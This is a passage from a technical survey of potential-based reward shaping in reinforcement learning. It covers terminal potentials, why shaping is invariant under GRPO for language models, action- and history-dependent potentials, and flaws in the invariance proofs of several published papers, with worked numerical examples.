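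Some time limits are part of the task, however. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that in such a task the agent must observe how much time remains, because the best action depends on it. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as it could within a limit. When it could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end and fall over, which is a good policy for a timed task but not for a robot that must keep going. When they instead treated the limit as a training convenience and bootstrapped from the last state, a robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

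The potential has to follow the same distinction. The shaped value of a state is V(s) − Φ(s), as shown in the proof of the theorem. Suppose a time limit stops the episode in a state with a true value of 0.9 and a potential of 0.8, so a well-trained learner estimates its shaped value as 0.1. If the last step includes the arrival term γ × 0.8 and the learner bootstraps with γ × 0.1, the two add up to γ × 0.9, which is correct. If the code sets the potential to zero at that point, only γ × 0.1 remains, and the update leaves out most of the state's value.

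Grześ calls for a zero potential at time limits too, as do Müller and Kudenko. The derivation of this rule sums rewards only up to the cut-off, so the rule suits a learner that does the same.

| Why the episode stopped | Value of what follows | Potential of the last state |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reached a goal or failed | 0 | 0 |
| The task's own time limit ran out | 0, with remaining time included in the state | 0 |
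| A training cut-off, and the learner bootstraps | The learner's shaped estimate | Φ(s), unchanged |
| A training cut-off, and the learner only adds up rewards | Ignored | 0 |

In the last row, the zero removes the bias from shaping, but the return still leaves out whatever the agent would have earned later.

Some planning algorithms deliberately keep the potential left over where a plan ends. R-max, for example, learns a model of the task and plans inside it, stopping each plan at any state the agent hasn't explored enough. Grześ observes that if these unknown states had zero potential, even a very informative potential elsewhere could not change the plan. R-max can therefore give unknown states positive potentials to direct exploration, as long as the potential is zero where the task really ends. A planner that compares only total returns gets no guidance from shaping rewards that add up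 to the same constant on every path, and much of language model training also compares only totals.

### Shaping whole answers from a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) model this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and rewards are not discounted. In training on reasoning problems, the model often receives a reward only once, when a program checks its final answer.

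With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, the shaping rewards for an answer add up to −Φ(prompt), so every answer to the same prompt gets the same amount, regardless of its length or quality. GRPO cancels this amount because it samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the prompt has a potential of 0.3. Shaping changes the rewards to 0.7, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but each answer is still 0.5 above or below it, so the training updates are identical.

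A valid potential added once per answer therefore has no effect on GRPO. If a whole-answer shaping term changes training, part of it must differ between answers to the same prompt. That part is a bonus that the invariance theorem does not cover, so it may change the optimal policy.

Shaping can still matter if the learner credits each token separately. The rewards from a given token onward then sum to the remaining task reward minus Φ(text so far). Li and colleagues show that the Φ term acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from the return that doesn't depend on the next token. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates more or less noisy. Any benefit from a valid potential must come from effects like these, because it doesn't change the ranking of finished answers.

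### The thinking reward model

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims policy invariance for a reward given once per answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted to reward clear and efficient reasoning as well as correct answers. They collected pairs of reasoning texts that both reached the correct answer and used a language model to judge which text in each pair was better organised. They trained a Thinking Reward Model on about 103,000 of these comparisons. On held-out pairs, its ranking matched the judge's 88.6% of the time.

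The training reward is

r = r_v × (1 − α + α × q)

where r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the quality score squeezed to lie between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer can therefore never rank below an incorrect one, either in the raw reward or after GRPO's rescaling. This protection comes from multiplying by r_v, and it would hold without any theorem about potentials.

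Zhang, Li and colleagues nevertheless present the reward as potential-based and state that it preserves the set of optimal policies for the correctness reward. Their potential for a partly written answer is its quality score if the answer will turn out correct, and 0 otherwise. The same opening lines can lead to a right or a wrong answer, so the potential isn't a function of the text so far, which already departs from the theorem. They then add up the differences and set the prompt's potential to zero, which leaves the remainder γⁿΦ(sₙ), the quality score of the finished answer.

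Their proof repeats the state-by-state argument from 1999 without setting the terminal potential to zero. The theorem covers only the case where that potential is zero, so it does not apply to the version they trained with. Setting it to zero would have made the shaping rewards add up to zero for every answer, which would have removed the quality score from the reward.

A prompt with two correct answers is a counterexample to the claim. If their quality scores are 0.9 and 0.3, they earn 0.98 and 0.86 under the gated reward. Always giving the second answer is then optimal under the correctness reward but not under the gated reward, so the set of optimal policies has changed.

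The change is mild if the model can find a correct answer to every prompt, because the best policy under the gated reward then always chooses the highest-quality correct answer. But real models get some prompts wrong, and a change that improves style on many prompts can reduce accuracy on others. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality of 0.3 earns 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77. One that is right 80% of the time with a quality of 0.95 earns a higher reward, 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. Since correct answers always earn at least 0.8, the policy with the highest gated reward must be at least 80% as accurate as the most accurate policy available.

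GRPO's rescaling also makes the quality score count for more than α suggests. When every answer in a group is correct, the correctness reward gives no signal, so the quality score, including its errors, alone determines which answers become more likely. For example, if two correct answers earn gated rewards of 0.98 and 0.86, division by the standard deviation gives them +1 and −1, and the result would be the same for any positive α. Training can also make a correct answer less likely in a mixed group. If six answers earn 0.99, one earns 0.81 and one is wrong, the average is about 0.84, so GRPO lowers the probability of the correct answer that earned 0.81.

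In the experiments, the reward raised average scores by about 2 to 4 percentage points over training on correctness alone, across three models and on both science and mathematics benchmarks. A valid whole-answer potential could not have produced this gain, because GRPO would have cancelled the potential's contribution. The results support using the quality score as a bonus to break ties between correct answers, and the gate is a sensible way to keep that bonus from rewarding wrong ones.

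### A length potential that states its conditions

*Length Value Model* treats the same issue more carefully. Its network reads an unfinished answer and predicts a number between −1 and 0, which is close to −1 when much text remains and close to 0 when little does. An appendix explains how to use this prediction as a potential for each token. This requires a frozen network, a matching discount factor, and a potential of zero at the token that ends the answer.

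Zero is the natural potential at the end of an episode, because a finished answer has no text left to write. The potential still has to be set to zero explicitly there, because the network's output can approach zero but never reach it.

With this potential, a token that brings the predicted end closer gets a higher shaping reward than one that delays it, but the shaping return for the whole answer is always −Φ(prompt). If the prompt has a potential of −0.6 and γ = 1, every answer gains 0.6, whether it has 50 tokens or 5,000. The shaping therefore gives no lasting incentive to be brief. *Length Value Model* distinguishes this use from a real length objective, which penalizes each token and does change which answers are best. A designer who wants shorter answers needs the length objective. The paper tests its predictions for controlling and forecasting length but reports no reinforcement learning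 with either reward, so whether the potential would speed up training is unknown.

### A learned bonus for human preferences

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims that shaping preserves the optimal policy when the main reward is a learned model of human preferences. The method, MeRLa, trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The network scores each complete response, and MeRLa adds 0.3 times this score to the main reward.

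To justify the claim, Chu writes the score as a sum of potential differences over the tokens. Chu correctly states in the proof sketch that this sum depends only on the initial and terminal states, then concludes that it does not depend on the policy. But the policy chooses the terminal state, which is the finished response, and the theorem does not require that state's potential to be zero.

MeRLa also includes a penalty that keeps the score close to this potential form, and Chu reports that the final penalty was only 0.0034. But the penalty doesn't restrict the score unless the potential is required to be zero where a response ends. Without that requirement, when γ = 1, any score for whole responses can be written exactly in this form by setting the potential to that score on finished responses and to zero on unfinished ones, so a low penalty is not evidence that the score preserves the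 optimal policy.

Unlike the thinking reward, this bonus has no gate. If two responses have main rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 and bonus scores of 0 and 1, their totals are 1.0 and 1.1, which reverses their ranking. That may be an improvement, since the main reward is only an estimate of what people prefer. With GRPO, MeRLa raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%. But Chu argues that the method cannot reduce performance in expectation because it preserves the optimal policy, and without a valid proof of that, the guarantee fails too. The bonus works as a second reward model and needs the same checks for errors and exploitation as the first.

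## Potentials that depend on actions: demonstrations and advice

A demonstration pairs states with the actions an expert took in them. Advice usually takes the same form, such as "if the pole leans left, push the cart left". A potential built from either source is therefore a function Φ(s,a) of both state and action, while the 1999 theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state. The first term of the telescoping sum now depends on the agent's action, which can change the optimal policy. No rule about how episodes end can fix this, because such rules address only the last term, where a nonzero terminal potential causes problems.

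### Why a recommended action loses value

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to potentials of this kind. Their look-ahead advice uses the difference

F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

where a' is the action the agent takes next, in s'. The potentials telescope as before. With a terminal potential of zero, the discounted shaping rewards from state s and action a onwards add up to −Φ(s,a). For a state potential the sum would be −Φ(s), which the agent can no longer change when it chooses an action. Here the sum depends on the choice.

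The state-by-state proof of the 1999 theorem gives the same result once Φ(s,a) replaces Φ(s) and the agent's actual next action replaces the best one. For any fixed policy, the Q-values of the shaped task are therefore

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

Shaping now subtracts each action's potential from its value, so the actions with the highest potential lose the most. Suppose an agent can end the episode with a reward of 1 or 0.8, and a demonstration gives the better action a potential of 0.5 and the other a potential of 0. Their shaped values are 0.5 and 0.8, so an agent that picks the larger value avoids the action that the expert recommended.

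A potential of 0.1 would have been harmless, since 0.9 is still greater than 0.8. The order flips once the gap in potential exceeds the gap in true value. In long tasks the gap in true value is often tiny. With γ = 0.99, wasting two steps on the way to a reward of 1 reduces the return by only about 0.02.

This happens because the agent receives the bonus γΦ(s',a') for the recommended action a' as part of the reward for the previous step, the one that led to s'. When it ranks its actions in s', it has already received that bonus, and only the deduction is still to come.

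The four-state task shows how this can make learning unstable. Suppose the potential is 0.5 for finishing from A and 0 for everything else. If the agent always finishes from A, the shaped value is 0.5 for finishing and 0.81 for stepping to B first, so a greedy agent switches to B. But a policy that always steps to B never finishes, so under that policy stepping to B has a shaped value of 0. Finishing still has a shaped value of 0.5, so the agent switches back. No greedy policy is stable, and a learner that keeps updating its ranking may alternate between the two policies.

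### Adding the potential back

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan fix this by choosing the action with the largest Q'(s,a) + Φ(s,a). In the example with two endings, the sums are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, which are the true values. The fix changes only the rule for choosing actions, not the training reward.

Any algorithm that stores and compares Q-values can apply this rule. Sarsa, which updates its estimates using the action it takes next, needs no other change. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, so it must also pick that action by Q' + Φ, both in the shaping reward and in its estimate of future return. *Reward Shaping Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2022) adds look-ahead advice to a potential that a neural network computes, so a learner trained on such a reward needs the same correction, however good the network is.

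For a learner that keeps a table, an equivalent fix is to start the Q-values at Φ, as with state potentials, but this has to replace the shaping reward. A learner that starts at Φ, also receives F and acts on its raw Q-values will follow the advice at first and then drift towards Q − Φ. The equivalence may fail for neural networks. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) argue this for state potentials, because gradient descent is sensitive to where it starts and different initial values produce different updates.

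Wiewiora and colleagues also proposed look-back advice, which compares the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s,a) − Φ(previous s, previous a)/γ

From any step onwards, these rewards add up to −Φ(previous s, previous a)/γ. The agent can no longer change that amount, so the ranking of its current actions stays the same without a correction. The last action of an episode is an exception. No later step subtracts its potential, so the code has to treat that potential as zero. Look-back advice also makes the reward for an action depend on how the agent arrived, which adds noise for a learner that sees only the current state. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) nevertheless suggests that look-back advice could outperform look-ahead advice, because it does not involve estimating a future action.

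### Learners without Q-values to correct

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After each episode, REINFORCE, the simplest of them, makes each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. With look-ahead advice, that return contains −Φ(s,a), so the method pushes the policy away from recommended actions. Xiao and colleagues show that subtracting the leftover potential terms from the return removes this bias, but it also removes every effect of the advice, making learning identical to REINFORCE without shaping. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) also calls plain policy gradient incompatible with external advice, and instead mixes the advice into the agent's action probabilities.

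Actor-critic methods offer a way out. They train a policy, the actor, alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each state. Xiao and colleagues train the critic on the shaped reward and add Φ(s,a) back only when they update the actor. The actor's learning signal is then

r + γ[Φ(s',a') + V'(s')] − V'(s)

where V' is the critic's estimate of the shaped value. Once the critic is accurate, the bracket averages to the true value of s', so the signal is unbiased. Early in training, when V' is still near zero, the bracket is mostly Φ(s',a'), and the advice can guide the actor.

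Correcting the action choice after training works only if the best policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the agent cannot tell some states apart, the best policy may have to choose randomly between actions. Xiao and colleagues point out that such a policy is hard to recover from the shaped values, because this requires averaging over whole trajectories.

The same issue arises in training language models, where each token is an action. When a small model learns from a larger teacher, a designer might add the teacher's log-probability or Q-value for each token to the reward. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that such terms do not telescope and can change the optimal policy. Suppose two answers have task rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the teacher gives them log-probabilities of −10 and −5, which the designer weights by 0.1. The totals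 are 0 and 0.4, so training favours the worse answer because the teacher is more likely to write it.

### Potentials from demonstrations

In 2015, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential by measuring how closely the agent's situation resembles a demonstrated one:

Φ(s,a) = max exp( −½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d) )

The maximum runs over all demonstrated states s_d in which the expert took the same action a. The matrix Σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance along each feature of the state. An exact match scores 1. With a single feature and Σ = 1, a state one unit away scores 0.61 and a state two units away scores 0.14. If the expert never took action a near s, the potential is close to 0. If two experts took different actions in the same state, both actions score 1 there, so the potential does not favor either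 one.

Suay, Brys and colleagues, in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describe this method as starting the Q-values at the potential, which is a valid way to handle the action term if it replaces the shaping reward. But they also say the agent received a shaping reward, and they do not say how it chose actions, so it is unclear from their scores for the method, reported below, whether the correction was in place. They add that Brys's team got better results from a few consistent demonstrations than from many, and that one was enough in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

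Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, replaced the similarity formula with generative models, which scale to more complex robot data. One version trains a model to estimate the density p(s,a) of the demonstrations and sets Φ = c log(p(s,a) + ε), where c is a weight and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Another uses the score of a network trained to distinguish demonstrated state-action pairs from generated ones. They state that the shaped task generally has a different optimal policy, so they train the actor to maximise Q' + Φ. This extends the 2003 repair from tabular learning to continuous actions.

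They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to insert a peg or move an object. The learner without shaping never found the goal. The density-based version learned both tasks, and the other version succeeded with four of five random seeds. In a simplified peg task, they then supplied demonstrations that lifted the peg needlessly high in places the best path had to pass through. The shaped agents still found the best path. A rival method that penalised departures from the demonstrations found it only when the penalty had a suitable weight.

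On a real robot arm, the shaped agent found a good policy after about 200 episodes and then got worse for a while. Wu and colleagues explain that the agent was straightening its path to save time, which made the peg hit its holder more often. The task reward had no penalty for contact, so the agent was leaving a safe demonstrated path for one that scored higher under the task reward. Policy-invariant shaping does not correct such omissions, because it preserves the optimal policy for the task reward as written.

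The correction also depends on the accuracy of Q'. Suppose a demonstrated action has a true value of 0.8 and a potential of 5, so its shaped value is −4.2. If the critic's estimate is 5% off, at −3.99, the corrected value is 1.01, which is higher than the value of a better action worth 0.9. When potentials are large, small relative errors can therefore lead to wrong choices. Wu and colleagues also note that a potential with sharp peaks around the demonstrated actions can trap the actor in a local optimum.

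### Using only the states of a demonstration

A designer can avoid the action term by ignoring the recorded actions and scoring only the states. Suay and colleagues did this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. They fit a weighted sum of state features to the demonstrations and use that sum as Φ(s). Since every action in a state has the same potential, no correction is necessary.

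Such a potential can still favour a good action, because it usually leads to a state with a higher potential. But the potential cannot distinguish two actions that lead to the same state, such as two grips that both lift the cup.

Suay and colleagues compared this potential with Brys's in a simple maze and in a version of the video game Super Mario. They also tested a dynamic potential over states and actions, learned from the same inferred reward. The table gives averages over 25 runs in the maze and 10 in Mario. Higher scores are better. The human demonstrator averaged 1,224 in Mario.

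| Learner | Maze, total over 150 episodes | Mario, total over 20,000 episodes | Mario, final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −151,526 | 20.1 million | 1,410 |
| Similarity potential, states and actions | −159,635 | 22.3 million | 1,268 |
| Inferred potential, states only | −93,592 | 22.3 million | 1,432 |
| Dynamic potential, states and actions | −113,689 | 25.7 million | 1,399 |

The state-only potential did best in the maze, although its first episode was the worst of any method. In Mario, the similarity potential sped up early learning, but the agent's final performance was close to the demonstrator's. Suay and colleagues attribute this to the reward for acting like the demonstrator. They expect the agent to catch up eventually, but this holds only if the agent chose its actions correctly.

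In Mario, the agent trained with the dynamic potential collected the most reward, passing the demonstrator after about 4,000 episodes, compared with 11,000 without shaping. Suay and colleagues incorrectly state that this potential preserves the optimal policy, a claim they take from an earlier method.

### Turning any advice into a potential

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) introduced the earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). The motivation was practical: experts would rather say directly which actions to reward than design potentials, which can cancel the encouragement they intend. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent repeats it there, the undiscounted shaping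 reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the encouragement disappears.

DPBA lets them do so and looks for a potential whose differences reproduce that reward. Write D(s,a) for the expert's reward. Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns a second value function, Φ, from the negative of the advice:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β[ −D(s,a) + γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) ]

Here β is a learning rate. At each step the agent receives the difference between successive estimates, γΦₜ₊₁(s',a') − Φₜ(s,a). Once Φ has converged, the bracket averages to zero, so on average

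γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = D(s,a)

The left side is the shaping reward, so after convergence the agent receives the raw advice as a reward, plus noise that averages out. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove this, since their aim was to reproduce the advice.

They also claim policy invariance. Adding up the shaping rewards from the first step leaves −Φ₀(s,a), where Φ₀ is the initial potential. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, they argue, the bias is zero and the agent can simply act on Q'. The two results cannot both be right, because together they would mean that a designer could add any bounded reward, including the bonus that sent the bicycle round in circles, without changing the task's optimal policy.

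Their experiments seemed to support the claim. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When this advice was added as a plain bonus, the agent found a cycle of moves that kept earning the bonus, and its performance got worse over time. With DPBA, it learned faster than without shaping. In Cart-Pole, the advice rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. DPBA agents ended up balancing the pole for an average of 9,982 of 10,000 steps, compared with 5,115 without shaping.

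Neither test could expose the problem, because the advice was good in both. In Cart-Pole, even the agent trained with the plain bonus reached 9,511 steps, since a cycle of rewards does no harm when the goal is to keep the episode going. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the plain bonus would still change the optimal policy there, because a perfectly still pole earns no advice reward. Their convergence proof implies the same for DPBA. In the grid, training lasted only 100 episodes and the learning rate for the Q-values kept falling, so the agent may have stopped learning before the advice could mislead it.

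Later work used the method before anyone found the error. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues used it in *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* to let people advise a game-playing agent while it learned, and Suay and colleagues based their dynamic potential on the same method.

### The error in the proof

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The sum that leaves −Φ₀(s,a) starts at the first step, so it describes only the first state and action that the agent visits. At a later step t, the remaining shaping rewards start from the potential at that time, and the correct relation is

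Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φₜ(s,a)

The bias is the current potential, and its initial value soon stops mattering. (A changing potential over states alone would not cause this problem, because −Φₜ(s) is still the same for every action.)

In the earlier example with endings worth 1 and 0.8, if the expert mistakenly awards 0.5 for the worse ending, that ending's potential starts at 0 and converges to −0.5. The shaped values are then 1 and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the agent chooses the worse ending, just as it would with a plain bonus of 0.5. Because DPBA learns Φ from the negative of the advice, the bias favours the advised action, whereas ordinary look-ahead advice penalises it.

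To test the result, Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an expert who gave the agent a reward of 1 for each move away from it. They trained Sarsa with γ = 0.3 and averaged 50 runs. Agents using DPBA did not converge to the optimal policy, and raising the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help.

This happens because moving back and forth next to the goal can earn more than entering it, even with such heavy discounting. Entering the goal earns 1. If every move away earns the advice reward of 1, moving away and back forever earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.10.

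Choosing actions by Q' + Φₜ corrects the method, and the corrected agents reached the optimal policy despite the bad advice. But when Behboudian and colleagues switched to an expert who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

The first update shows how good advice can discourage the action it recommends. Suppose β = 0.1, all estimates start at zero, and the agent takes an action for which the expert gives a reward of 1. The potential of that action falls to −0.1. The shaping reward for the step uses the potential from before the update, so it is still 0, and Q' does not change. The corrected value of the advised action is now 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, below that of every untried action. As Behboudian and colleagues explain, the latest Φ is more negative than the values that have already entered Q', so the correction discourages the advised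 behaviour until Q' reflects the latest Φ. The correction then cancels the shaping in Q', and the advice has no effect.

### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only and learns Φ from the advice as in DPBA. It then chooses the action with the largest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

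The minus sign appears because advised actions have negative potentials. The weight ξ on the advice starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode. It reaches 0 after C episodes, and from then on the agent is an ordinary learner.

PIES found the optimal policy in the 2 × 2 grid even with the misleading expert. With good advice, it learned only slightly faster than plain Sarsa there, because the task takes few episodes anyway. The gains were clearer in the 20 × 20 grid and in Cart-Pole, where PIES also beat the corrected DPBA.

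It guarantees that if the underlying algorithm converges to an optimal policy from any starting point, it will still do so once the advice is gone. This requires enough remaining training and exploration to undo the effects of bad advice. An agent that stops exploring when the advice disappears may never try the actions that the advice steered it away from. While ξ is 1, the agent ranks its actions by Q − Φ, as an uncorrected DPBA agent does, so bad advice can lead it into the same loops. This may be a serious problem on a physical robot, though it matters little in simulation.

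The main drawback of PIES is having to choose C, because a large C prolongs the damage from bad advice and a small one discards good advice early. In the 2 × 2 grid, Behboudian and colleagues set C to 5 for the misleading expert and 50 for the good one, after trying several values for each. They used 100 in the larger grid and 200 in Cart-Pole. A designer who knew that the advice was misleading would not use it, so these results show PIES at its best rather than with a C chosen in advance.

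Fading is also a poor fit for tasks where the agent needs extra guidance to find any reward. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states in place of expert advice. PIES did not outperform an agent that kept the bonus, even though a permanent bonus can change the optimal policy.

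## Potentials that depend on history, plans and subgoals

A potential over actions can change the optimal policy because the amount that shaping subtracts depends on which action the agent chooses. A potential that depends on history subtracts the same amount from every action, as a potential over states does, because the history is already fixed when the agent chooses. Designers have good reason to want such potentials, since an agent at a locked door, for example, has better prospects if it has already picked up the key.

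### Adding and subtracting the same history

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, write h for the list of states visited so far and h' for the same list with the new state added. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(h') − Φ(h)

At the next step h' takes the place of h, so the rewards telescope as they do for a potential over states, and the ranking of actions stays the same:

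Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(h)

Their potential is Φ(h) = ηc(h), where c(h) is the number of subgoals achieved so far and η is a constant. A simpler potential, high only in the subgoal states, worked badly in their experiments. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1 in a subgoal state, the agent gains 0.99 on arrival and loses 1 when it leaves. With the count and η = 1, it also gains 0.99 on arrival, but then loses only 0.01 per step until the next subgoal.

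People supplied the subgoals for a grid world with four rooms, a pinball game and a robot task of picking up an object. The agents learned faster than agents without shaping and agents using other subgoal methods. (The published pseudocode does not reset the potential to zero when an episode ends, so a route through more subgoals keeps a larger remainder.)

### The enlarged state

Most potentials that depend on history need only a short summary of it, such as the current step of a plan. The designer can add this summary to the state, as Ng and colleagues did with their numbered flags, and the 1999 theorem then applies to the expanded state. Bahrpeyma points out that such a potential is not a dynamic potential, even if the same position scores differently later in the task. The score changes because the summary is different, while the function stays fixed.

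Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, apply this to tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "fetch the cube, then take it to the shelf, and never enter the red zone". Software turns each instruction into an automaton whose state q records how much of it the agent has carried out. The potential is high when the agent is close to its next subgoal and low when it is close to something it must avoid. The shaping reward is

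F = γΦ(s',q') − Φ(s,q)

If a step changes the automaton state, the first term uses the new automaton state. Cloete and colleagues prove invariance for this pair, set the terminal potential to zero, and rescale their scores only between episodes. The policy's input also includes the remaining subgoals, which the potential depends on.

In the hardest test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up coloured cubes and place them. Shaping raised success rates from near zero to between 76% and 97%, depending on the instruction. It made little difference in two simpler environments, where finding the subgoals was apparently not the obstacle.

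The summary can also be a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in. In 2016, Eck and colleagues used potentials over beliefs to plan in tasks where the agent cannot observe the full state. But some potentials depend on the learner, for example on its value estimates or stored experience. The enlarged state would then have to include those too, and Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee over such a state does not imply that the optimal policies of the original task are preserved.

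Time is easy to overlook as part of the state. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, train agents on recorded data and have a language model write a function that assigns each state a subgoal number k. Their potential is

Φ = −(t/T)(1/k)

where t is the current time step and T the maximum length of an episode. In an episode of up to 100 steps, the same position in subgoal 1 has a potential of −0.1 at step 10 and −0.5 at step 50. The theorem therefore applies to the state together with t, but Gu and colleagues define the policy over the state alone.

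They also claim that the shaping keeps the original optimum while penalising longer successful paths. The potential is 0 at the start, so if the terminal potential is also 0, the shaping rewards add up to 0 on every path. Discounting already makes the task reward favour short paths. Any further penalty on long paths would have to come from a nonzero terminal potential, which would remove the guarantee that the optimum is preserved.

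### When the learner cannot see the history

If the policy does not receive the summary, the shaping rewards still telescope along every path. Every policy's return from the start shifts by −Φ(h₀), where h₀ is the initial history, so the best policy among those that depend only on the state remains the best. But a learner that stores one value per state cannot represent a different Φ(h) for each history. Okudo and Yamada's formula has the same problem, because its right side depends on the history while its left side depends only on the state and action.

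A small example shows that this can do more than slow learning down. From a start S, the agent can go directly to a crossing M, or first pick up a flag at F and then go to M. From M it steps to the goal and earns a reward of 1. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be 0.5 once the agent has the flag, and 0 before that and at the goal. The task return is 0.9 for the direct route and 0.81 for the detour.

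A learner that observes the flag gets both values right. If the learner observes only its position and updates each estimate from the next one, as Q-learning does, its value for M depends on which route the agent has been taking, because the last step earns 1 without the flag and 0.5 with it.

| Agent's habit | Stored value of M | Direct route appears worth | Detour appears worth |
|---|---|---|---|
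| Always direct | 1 | 0.9 | 1.215 |
| Always by the flag | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The detour looks better in both rows, so the agent chooses the worse route. The agent receives the potential when it picks up the flag, but the later deduction lowers the value of M for both routes. A learner that uses complete returns from S, such as REINFORCE, gets returns of 0.9 and 0.81 and ranks the routes correctly, although the differing deductions at M make its returns noisier. The simplest fix is to tell the learner whether it has the flag. Okudo and Yamada asked people for subgoals along a good path, so a pull towards those subgoals would probably have done little harm.

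Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the history cover everything the agent has experienced in training, including earlier episodes. They treat the learning algorithm as a policy over states that include this history. They prove that a shaping reward preserves the optimal learning algorithm in every such problem if and only if it is a discounted difference of potentials over that history.

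An ordinary policy uses only the current state, so it needs a further condition. Lidayan and colleagues show that a potential is sufficient if it is bounded and never falls during training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, so policies can then gain little by raising it further. The best policy under the shaped reward is then nearly optimal for the task, but not necessarily optimal.

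They tested this in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to reach a goal on the other. Each step gives a reward of -1. When they added the car's distance from the valley floor as a bonus, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a state potential preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. They then used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far in training as the potential. This record does not fall when the car rolls back, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

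Because this record carries over between episodes, the terminal potential is not zero. Once the record has levelled off, the potential acts like any positive constant and favours early endings if the learner counts rewards only up to the end of an episode. This bias is harmless in Mountain Car, which already rewards finishing quickly.

### A bonus at every change of subgoal

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model to turn an instruction into a list of subgoals, such as "pick up the key", and to score each state from 0 to 1 for closeness to the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s,g) is this score times a positive constant c. When the agent passes a completion test for g, the program moves on to the next subgoal.

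Hounwanou and colleagues state a proof that the shaping preserves the optimal policies however wrong the scores are. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s',g) − Φ(s,g)

Both terms use the subgoal that was in force when the agent left s. The published algorithm calculates this reward before it checks whether to change the subgoal.

The terms telescope while g stays the same. Suppose that step t takes the agent to s' and the subgoal then changes from g_old to g_new. Discounted to the start of the episode, the agent has received γ^(t+1)Φ(s',g_old) for arriving in s'. On leaving, it pays γ^(t+1)Φ(s',g_new). Each change of subgoal therefore leaves

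γ^(t+1)[Φ(s',g_old) − Φ(s',g_new)]

The published proof omits this remainder. It applies the 1999 argument to the pair (s,g) and keeps only the starting potential and a final term that vanishes. Omitting the remainder would be correct if the first term of F used the new subgoal.

A completed subgoal should score close to 1 and a new one lower, so the remainder usually acts as a bonus for completing subgoals. If the plan never changes, the agent can collect each bonus only once, but the bonuses can still change the best route when the plan contains an unnecessary subgoal. Unnecessary subgoals are common. Hounwanou and colleagues had the language model Qwen-2.5 14B plan 20 MiniGrid tasks, and its plans averaged 8 subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the hand-written plans.

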